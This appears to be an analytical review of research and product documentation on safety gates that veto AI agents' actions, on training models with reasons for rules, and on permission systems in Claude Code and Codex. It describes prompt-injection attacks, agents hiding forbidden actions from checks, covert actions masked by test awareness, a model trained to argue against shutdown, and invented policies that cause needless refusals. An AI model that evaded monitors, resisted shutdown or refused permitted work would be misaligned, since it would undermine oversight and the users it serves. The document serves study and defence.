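More accurate reasons had mixed results. In another version, the gate tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened, though a correct report about one action can't prevent a different mistake several steps later. Compared with predicted reasons, these reports raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen's scores fell to 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, and GLM's changed by less than 1.5 points.

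An agent can try to follow the advice it gets when blocked and still end up doing the unsafe thing, as happened in one simulated kitchen. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug near a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch off the strip, so it proposed pouring again. This time the prediction model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output recorded that the strip was still on. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

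Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts as optional advice, with no veto. In the digital workflows, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten of the forecasts they asked for, but the rate of recorded corrections from unsafe to safe ranged from zero to 20%, depending on the model. A changed action is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the warning. Qwen's overall safety score was 3.4 points lower with optional forecasts than with none. In some runs, agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of a plan they had already made.

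### Telling an agent to revise or to stop

Every extra check and revision takes time and costs money. In Zhao and colleagues' digital workflows, agents with the predictive gate used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as agents without it. The agent would save effort if it knew whether another attempt could succeed, but a bare denial doesn't include that information.

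Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a gate with three verdicts. "Proceed" lets the action run. "Update" sends the agent an explanation and a request to revise its plan. "Refuse" is an instruction to decline the request and end the task. The explanation covers what the user wants, what the agent is about to do, whether the two match and what the danger is. The agent can revise its plan at most three times per step.

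The gate is designed mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in text that the agent reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Refusing everything would stop the attack, but the user would lose the summary. With an "update", the agent can skip the forwarding and still write the summary.

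The main test paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the attacker's tool even once. These are averages over four agents and two ways of planting the instruction:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Three verdicts, before training | 5% | 26% | 57% |
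| Three verdicts, after training | 10% | 69% | 20% |

The trained gate reduced successful attacks from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised task completion from 28.45% to 68.60%. These results depended heavily on choosing the right verdict. The untrained gate used the same underlying model and could also ask for a revision, but it tended to treat a partly unsafe plan as wholly harmful. Training taught the gate to ask for revisions more often, but about twice as many attacks succeeded as with the untrained gate. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that the attacker's text stays in the conversation, so an agent that tries again can fall for it again.

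Sun and colleagues also compared their gate with ToolSafe, an earlier system that gives the agent a more general hint, such as "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls". With the agent Qwen3-32B, between 6% and 12% of attacks succeeded under both systems. The agent completed about 61% of users' tasks with the new gate but at most 16% with ToolSafe. This difference may not be due only to the more specific explanation, because the two gates also ran on different models that made different decisions. When the researchers put ToolSafe's model into their own system, the agent refused about nine in ten requests and completed almost nothing. The comparison therefore supports the combination of verdict, explanation and training, but can't show how much the explanation contributed.

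Prompt injection is also a favourable setting for giving reasons. The agent is trying to help the user, but an attacker has misled it, and the explanation exposes the trick. Once the agent understands this, it has no motive to get around the gate. A rule that blocks the user's own goal is a harder test, because the agent can further that goal by evading the rule.

Few agents needed all three revisions. Of 1,885 "update" verdicts, 93.4% led to a clear "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, 4.1% took one more round, and 2.5% reached the limit. A low limit therefore affects few cases when the explanation points to a workable change. It also gives an agent fewer chances to work out a rule by trial and error, as the applicant did with the secret loan limit.

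*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) set a similar limit. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, operated a desktop computer on 45 tasks with harmless instructions but hidden opportunities to do damage. In one task, the user asked it to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also held entries from other sites that the agent was supposed to keep. When the gate blocked an action, it returned a short reason, and the agent could try twice more from the same screen. If the gate rejected those attempts too, the run ended and counted as a failure.

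| Outcome | No gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped by the retry limit | 0 | 2 (4.4%) |

The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe one. The retry limit stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had ended safely without the gate. These differences are too small to show that the gate helped. Every blocked agent also received a reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the veto.

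The gate also missed many hazards. It classified about 80% of actions correctly in a broader test, but only half of those from tasks like these. If it let an unsafe action through, the agent received no explanation to learn from.

The limit of two retries applied to each screen, so the count restarted after every action the gate approved. This prevented an agent from getting stuck at one point, but over a long task the agent could still collect many reasons and use them to work out what the gate would accept.

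## Training studies: whether models that learn the reasons follow the rules better

When Sankar and colleagues gave agents feedback after a veto, each new task still started with the same model. Training changes the model. A developer can show the model examples of correct behaviour, teach it the rules and the reasons for them, or just penalise it when it breaks them.

Most of the studies that compare these options favour including reasons. Depending on the study, though, "reasons" can mean a rule that the model cites, an explanation of why the rule exists, or step-by-step thinking about a particular request.

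### Deliberative alignment

In older safety training, developers used written rules to produce or grade example answers, but the model never saw the rules and had to infer them from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the rules directly. OpenAI used it for o1 and related models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The method has five steps:

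1. OpenAI trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules. It writes reasoning that cites the rules, then an answer.
3. A judge model that can also see the rules grades the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the request and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without them.
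5. The model practises on more requests, and a judge with access to the rules rewards good answers.

After the fourth step, the model has to recall the rules because it can no longer read them. In one example, a user encoded a request for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request, recalled a rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier model:

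| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Requests with images: no unsafe answer | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

On the difficult requests, unsafe answers fell from about 29% to 8%, and o1's needless refusals did not increase. On requests with images, needless refusals fell from 52% to 4%, while unsafe answers rose from 1% to 4%. The two models differ in other ways, including o1's general training in reasoning, so it isn't possible to tell from the table how much of the change came from deliberative alignment.

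A model that recalls rules from memory can invent one that doesn't exist. OpenAI used another model to check about 102,000 chains of thought from an early version of o1, and the checking model flagged 91 cases in which o1 had invented a policy and withheld something because of it. In one case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application. o1 decided this would be a kind of academic cheating and refused, telling the user only that it couldn't help.

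Developers can also train a small model on reasoning written by a larger one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examines this method with seven teacher models and six students. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, and a more capable teacher didn't always produce a safer student. The unsafe answers were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before training. Many of the unsafe answers still contained safety reasoning, so a model that can discuss a rule won't necessarily follow it.

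OpenAI later changed its approach. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it used refusal training for o3 and trained GPT-5 Thinking to give safe answers.

### Covert actions and test awareness

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used deliberative alignment to teach two models rules against covert actions (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and underperforming on purpose (OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

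Schoen and colleagues doubted that the training explained the whole drop. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The same 0.4% score would come from a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. The Reddit studies could not tell users who followed a rule from users who hid their violations, and this experiment has a similar problem despite controlling the conditions much more closely.

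### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to include reasons in examples of good behaviour. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%.

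For another version, they told the model to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human authority while it wrote the examples, then deleted this instruction before training. The AI in these examples also resisted the temptation, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. These reasons appeared in the visible response because the model's hidden thinking was switched off. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

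These examples closely resembled the test. Training on them lowered the measured rate of misconduct but didn't improve results in broader audits that used different situations. The researchers therefore tried training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This matched the best earlier result with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

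The effect of the advice data depended heavily on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution. The model misbehaved about 1% of the time when trained with that step, but still did so 19% of the time without it. Rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so better reasons may not explain the whole difference.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated the reasons for a rule from other detail more carefully. They trained models on documents that discussed a set of rules, then on examples of good behaviour. In a simple experiment, they trained two models on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things.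 The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions.

In the main comparison, Li and colleagues wrote three versions of the same five safety rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. The models then received the same amount of training on each version. The researchers looked for cases in which a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action:

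| Model | Rules only | More detailed rules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This is the most direct evidence from training on whether learning the reasons for rules helps models evade them. The models that learned the reasons twisted the rules less often, and replacing the reasons with extra detail of the same length didn't help as much. The reasons explained the purpose of each rule but not how a gate checks it. A description of the check would be more useful to a model trying to get around the rule.

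In a broader test, the combined training reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. A method based on the first training stage of deliberative alignment reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. With far more examples, that method caught up on Qwen3, where both methods came close to zero. Learning the rules and reasons beforehand may therefore greatly reduce the amount of training data needed, but it doesn't always lead to a better model.

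### Refusals that generalise

Reasoning also helps models refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained one copy of a Llama model to refuse harmful requests directly. Another copy learned to reason about each request, check its own reasoning and then refuse. The researchers measured how often each copy gave a harmful answer:

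| Form of the request | Refusal only | Reasoning and refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5% | 0% |
| Known jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 4% |
| Cipher role-play | 58% | 0% |
| Request in the past tense | 50% | 17% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92% | 44% |

Both models did well on plain requests, so testing only those would have missed most of the difference between them. The refusal-only model also seemed capable of safer answers than it usually gave. When the researchers took the safest of 64 answers to each jailbreak prompt, its failure rate fell from 45.5% to 5%.

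In a smaller experiment, reasoning alone cut failures on the cipher attack from 50% to 2.5% but barely affected failures on the jailbreak prompts (30%, compared with 31.5% for refusals alone). With a self-check added, a model could label its draft extremely harmful and then give the answer anyway. The failure rate on the jailbreak prompts fell to 4.5% only when the model also had to base its final answer on the check.

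Long reasoning may be unnecessary. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short or template reasoning improved safety about as much as longer reasoning. Training with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or made the model's reasoning worse.

Reasons don't automatically prevent needless refusals, though. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training response into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They trained copies of a Llama model on either part or on both:

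| Training response | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreak-style harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 46% | 25% |
| Refusal and reason | 40% | 21% |
| Reason only | 65% | 20% |

Adding a reason to the stock refusal made the model slightly safer against jailbreaks, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests. The large improvement came from removing the stock refusal. A Mistral model showed the same pattern. Kim and Kim think this is because the repeated phrase teaches a model to react to alarming words, so that it might refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon, for instance.

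The wording of the reason mattered too. Llama answered 75% of the harmless requests when the training reasons named the forbidden act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and 63% when they referred vaguely to "this kind of behavior". But with the specific reasons, the model also complied with slightly more of the plain harmful requests.

### Other explanations for the gains

The content of a reason sometimes matters less than it seems. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to box its answers to maths questions, then asked it other kinds of questions. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training response also began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

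But the statement "This is one question from a larger set of problems" raised it to 62.5%, even though it doesn't mention boxes. The researchers couldn't explain why. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%. A study that compares examples with and without reasons but has no filler condition could therefore overestimate the effect of the reasons. The "reason" in this experiment was also just a rule, since it didn't explain why anyone would want boxed answers.

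Reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against being shut down. In new situations, it argued most strongly when its training responses had explained why its survival mattered. In a separate experiment, they found that later training on harmless material could erase good behaviour without reducing the model's general ability. An operator who adapts a model for customer service might weaken its earlier safety training in the same way.

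Some methods work well without teaching any reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with two that adjust the model's internal representations. Persuasive attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the reasoning method, but 2% and 4% against the other two.

OpenAI's midtraining study is a more direct counterexample. OpenAI trained a model on about 230,000 documents, many of them fictional, in which AIs chose well and the text explained why they had avoided the alternative. This improved the model's answers to similar multiple-choice questions. But in tests where the model acted as an agent, it behaved no better overall than a model trained without the documents or one trained on documents about AIs choosing badly.

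That result may be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that documents about specific rules and examples of following them worked much better together than either did alone. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents, so its model was trained on reasons but no such examples. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with further safety training, and the benefits lasted.

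### When a veto is only a penalty

A developer can also turn a gate's verdict into a numerical reward for training the model. *RUBAS* (2026) uses this kind of method as a baseline. A guard model scores each of the agent's attempts as 1 if it is safe and −1 if it isn't, and the developer combines this score with a reward for completing the task. The task reward is necessary because the agent could otherwise get a perfect safety score by doing nothing.

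Suppose the bank's agent receives −1 for raising a card limit without the customer's confirmation. It can't tell from that score whether to ask the customer, try a smaller increase or leave limits alone. It can learn to ask only if it happens to try asking during training and gets a better score. If it never does, it may learn to avoid limit changes altogether.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this a credit-assignment bottleneck, because a single score doesn't show which part of an attempt was wrong. Its method shows the model a text explanation of the failure, such as a program's error message, and checks how the model's predictions change. It then trains the model to make the improved predictions without the explanation. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains a model to make its first attempt match the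 one it makes after criticism. Like deliberative alignment, both methods train the model to answer as if it had the helpful text when it doesn't.

Penalising a model only for what a check catches can also hide the conduct instead of ending it. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model kept attempting forbidden actions in a form the check did not detect.

No published study appears to have trained an agent's model on the messages that a real gate sent it. Some similar studies trained the gate instead. Sun and colleagues trained their gate to write better explanations, while the agent only read them during the task. *ToolSafe* (2026) also trained its guard and left the agent unchanged.

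The successful studies used reasons written or selected for training. Real veto messages are likely to be less suitable, because they are often brief and usually concern a single call. Training on a thousand messages that read "confirmation missing" could teach the bank's agent to ask customers first, or just to claim that they had confirmed if the gate doesn't check.

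## Deployed products: what operators, customers and the model are told today

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published what their coding agents tell each party after a block. In these products, the user is the developer who gives the agent its task, and the operator is the administrator who sets the rules for a company's developers. When the gate in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, blocks an action, the model may get back only the name of the rule the action matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]".

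### After a block in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who approve requests so often stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. It became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the default on every plan for people who work in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

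In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and auto mode prompted the user to decide what to do next.

Under the March design, the model received the reason for a block and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In most sessions today, the reason is just the rule's name. An agent that tried to publish a report would learn that the rule concerned sending data outside the company, but not whether the problem was the site, the contents of the report or the lack of the user's permission.

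The user can find out more than the model can. A short notice names the tool and the rule, and a list of recent denials shows the full command. Anthropic's guide for administrators also explains how to print the full wording of any built-in rule.

Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier returns no usable answer, such as a garbled response. The user then sees "Not run" instead of "Denied", and the model receives a message about whether to try again later or move on. This avoids one problem with a bare denial, which doesn't show whether the action broke a rule or the check itself failed. But these blocks don't appear in the list of recent denials, so anyone relying on that list would miss them.

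A user who disagrees with a denial can mark the action for a retry, and Claude Code then tells the model that it may try again. The user can also give permission in their next message, which has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't identify the branch of code whose history would be overwritten. Permission normally covers one action, and it can't override every rule. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination.

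### When the blocks repeat

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These limits are the same as at launch, and users can't change them. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

At launch, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, because nobody was there to ask. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task. The decision isn't handed to a person, and the operator may learn about the blocks only from a log.

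Anthropic gives two accounts of what repeated blocks mean. The March post describes the limits as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. The current documentation says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Either could be true of a particular session, and the two call for opposite responses, but the user can't tell which applies from the number of blocks alone.

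Handing the decision to a person may also be a weak safeguard. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time if they had seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. A request that appears only after several blocks is also rarer than the ones they saw, so it may get more attention. People seem to read some requests closely, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. I therefore think a request that follows repeated blocks should look different from a routine one, and should list the earlier blocks and the reasons for them.

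### Correcting wrong blocks

By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories linked to it. It treats everything else as external, so it can block a push to another of the company's repositories or a file transfer to a team's cloud storage. An administrator can correct this by naming the repositories, storage and internet domains that the company trusts.

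The entries are ordinary sentences, and Anthropic recommends writing them as if describing the systems to a new engineer. It suggests starting with the company's code-hosting account and main internal services, since listing these resolves the most common wrong blocks. Claude Code can also draft the entries from a project's files and recent commands, and offers to do so after several blocks.

Some wrong blocks happen because the classifier didn't receive a relevant fact. When Claude Code itself sends an action for review, it includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but leaves out the commands' results. If the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the answer doesn't reach the classifier, so the user or administrator may have to supply it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because command results can contain instructions planted by an attacker.

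The right correction depends on what the agent was trying to do. If it needs a destination throughout the task, the administrator can add that destination to the trusted list. If the company wants a certain command to run without review every time, it can add a standing rule. If the action is unusual and needed only once, the user can give permission. A standing rule is the riskiest option because it still applies after people have forgotten why they added it.

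Administrators can also weaken the gate by accident. If they write their own list of blocked actions and omit the marker that stands for the defaults, they lose all of that list's built-in rules. Claude Code has a command that reviews custom rules and flags any that are ambiguous or likely to cause wrong blocks.

### How often auto mode blocks harmless actions

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is designed to be cautious, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the launch version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%.

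The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

A rate of 0.4% per action can still affect many sessions. If wrong blocks are independent of one another, a session with *n* harmless actions has this chance of at least one:

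1 − 0.996<sup>n</sup>

That is about 10% for 26 actions and 33% for 100. Anthropic argues that a wrong block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent is prompted to look for another way and finds one. It hasn't said how often that happens.

The August announcement doesn't give an updated rate of wrong blocks, though Anthropic had changed the classifier's rules since March. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure can't show that, because at the March rate, wrong blocks alone would produce the same 10% if each session had 26 harmless actions. Someone would have to read a sample of the denials to find out whether they were right.

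### What OpenAI's Codex tells each party

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent decides on these requests instead of the user. The comparison below uses OpenAI's rules as of May 2026, but OpenAI released a newer version that summer.

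| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Usually the name of the rule | A written rationale, and an instruction to find a materially safer path or ask the user |
| What the user can see | A notice with the rule's name, and a list of denials | A list of up to ten recent denials |
| Effect of repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session: Claude Code asks the user again | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews: the current turn stops |
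| How the user can override a block | Approve a retry, or give specific permission | Approve one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again |
| How an administrator corrects blocks | Name trusted systems | Rewrite the company's part of the policy, or widen the sandbox |

The main difference is that Codex can get a written rationale identifying which fact counted against its request, while Claude usually has to work this out from the rule's name. Experiments on agents suggest that more specific feedback helps them recover, but nobody has compared these two products on that point. However, a short label lets the operator count blocks by rule and look up the rule's exact wording.

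Codex also treats a timeout differently from a denial. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the model is told that the delay doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

OpenAI advises operators dealing with wrong blocks to look first at the sandbox. If the reviewer keeps receiving routine requests, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox's boundary so that the agent no longer needs to ask, for instance by letting it write to one extra folder. It warns against teaching the reviewer to approve such requests forever.

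*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's own use of the product. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 for review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

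The same seven denials are 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions, so a company can make its gate look much less intrusive by choosing the larger total. In a sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is the closest OpenAI figure to a rate of wrong blocks, but it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4% because it covers only requests to leave the sandbox, and some users may have approved actions they should have rejected.

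Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They attribute this partly to the rationale given with every denial, but they have no denials without one for comparison. They also monitor for attempts to game the reviewer but haven't said how many they found, so readers can't tell whether the rationales make gaming more or less common.

### What a count of denials hides

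Companies often restrict agents through the computer's own security settings, which block actions without a stated reason. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under such settings. The agents attempted 89 tasks, three times each. Under the strictest policy, they could reach only their own developer's service and a fixed list of 205 internet domains, could write to only a few folders, and had no administrator privileges.

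Nobody told the agents about these limits. An agent that tried to reach a blocked site received only the standard web error code for "forbidden", and one that tried to change a protected file received an ordinary system error.

Of the 2,051 strict trials with complete records, 675 (33%) included at least one block:

| Restriction | Trials that met it | Average denials in those trials |
|---|---|---|
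| Network | 500 | 10.5 |
| Administrator privileges | 283 | 1.4 |
| Protected files | 158 | About 1 |

(The last average follows from the study's other figures.) Network denials made up 90.5% of the total, mainly because agents kept trying. An operator who looked only at the total might therefore overlook that 42% of the trials with a block had hit the limit on privileges.

Half of all denials also came from just five of the 88 tasks with usable records. Another 48 tasks had one to five denials each, and 14 had none. This concentration is the most useful part of such a log for an operator, who could read those five tasks first and check whether the agent needs something that the policy could safely allow.

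Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy because they required something it forbade. Two-thirds of the trials on those tasks included a block, compared with about one in seven on tasks whose standard solution still worked. Better feedback can't make these tasks possible, so an operator has to change either the task or the policy.

A count of denials also doesn't show how much a block cost. Davidovich and colleagues ran one software-building task 100 times with no restrictions and 100 times under the strict policy. The agent succeeded 84% of the time in both cases, but the median cost per run almost tripled under the policy. On this task and another like it, nearly all of the added cost came from building substitutes for what the policy had blocked. One denial that leads to a long workaround can therefore cost more than ten denials from quick retries.

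Agents rarely gave up early. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the strict policy reduced success from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the extra failures were runs that used up their time or produced a wrong solution. On some tasks, trials with more blocks failed more often, but harder routes may have caused both the blocks and the failures.

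The log can be incomplete. Twelve agents each attempting 89 tasks three times make 3,204 strict trials, but the count of blocks leaves out more than a third of those trials. If long runs were more likely to have incomplete records, the true number of denials per trial could be higher.

### What an operator's record should hold

To judge a veto afterwards, the operator needs to know which action the agent proposed, which rule stopped it, which facts the gate relied on and what happened next. For the bank's blocked card limit, a useful record might look like this:

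| Record | Example | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Action proposed | Raise the limit from $3,000 to $5,000 | Whether the agent asked for the right thing |
| Rule | The customer must confirm the new limit | Whether this rule should apply |
| Facts used | No confirmation on file at 10:42 | Whether the gate had the right information |
| Message to the model | "Confirmation missing" | Whether the agent could tell what to do |
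| Outcome | Customer confirmed, limit raised at 10:44 | Whether the veto led to a recovery |

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a gate that can let an agent's call through, block it, or return corrective feedback such as "Missing required parameter user_id". After getting feedback, the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a limit that the operator sets. If it still fails, the gate blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the complete history of the interaction and all the feedback.

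That person can see whether the agent ignored clear advice or received the same unhelpful message each time, which a count of three denials would not show. In tests on simulated office and customer-service tasks, the gate corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures and disrupted 0.5% of correct behaviour. Naik and colleagues did not report whether people made better decisions with the full history.

Claude Code supplies some of these fields. When auto mode denies an action, it can send the operator's software the tool's name, the exact input, an identifier for the call and the reason for the denial, according to Anthropic's technical reference. The operator would have to add the facts behind the decision and what the agent did next.

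This record also covers only auto mode's own denials. It omits actions that a user rejected by hand and actions that matched one of the company's absolute bans. A company can record these too by logging every call before it runs, which Claude Code allows. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer by default, and OpenAI suggests having Codex analyse them before anyone changes the policy.

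Detailed records can expose secrets. If a gate stops an agent from sending out a password, the exact input in the log may contain that password. Operators therefore need to restrict who can read the log, and they may need to give the customer or the model a shorter version.

### What a customer learns from a refusal

Developers using Claude Code can open a list of denials, but a customer talking to a bank's agent usually sees only the agent's reply. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with. It also covers partial help, in a passage that the blogger thezvi sums up in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* as a rule to be open about holding back.

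OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A further revision on 29 October clarified the guidance on oversight and on what people intend, and removed most of the detailed style advice, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A business that based its refusal messages on an older version should check whether the advice it used is still there.

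OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said users could always get "a transparent experience" from OpenAI's own consumer products. This does little for the bank's customer, who can't raise a card limit through ChatGPT and depends on the bank to decide how much the agent will explain.

To do so, the bank has to know about the refusal, and Anthropic's "refusal" label covers only responses that a classifier has cut off. Davidovich and colleagues found that safety checks run by Anthropic and OpenAI interfered with 98 of their trials, across five of the 12 agents. A refusal from Anthropic's check always ended the trial, but the software for OpenAI's models retried when a response broke off. These checks respond to the content of a request and didn't intervene more often under stricter policies. A business that recorded only its own gate's denials could mistake such a refusal for an ordinary failure.

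### Requests passed to another model

A developer can also avoid a visible refusal by sending the request to a different model. By default, when Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, this happened to 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5. They kept the default because it is what a company would use, and they caution that the results describe the combined service rather than Fable 5 alone.

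When a safety check switches a request to a second model, the user still gets an answer, which is often better than a refusal. But if nobody mentions the switch, the user has no reason to correct a misunderstanding or complain, and the business may blame the wrong model for a poor answer. I think the developer should at least tell the business which model answered each request and whether a safety check caused the switch. The business could then decide whether its customers need to know, as they might if the second model gave worse advice.

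Naming the model once per task may not be enough to reveal every substitution. When Claude Code gives part of a job to a second agent, the record of the finished work gives the model that agent started on. The operator can spot a substitution made at the start, because that model will differ from the one Claude requested, but can't spot one made partway through.
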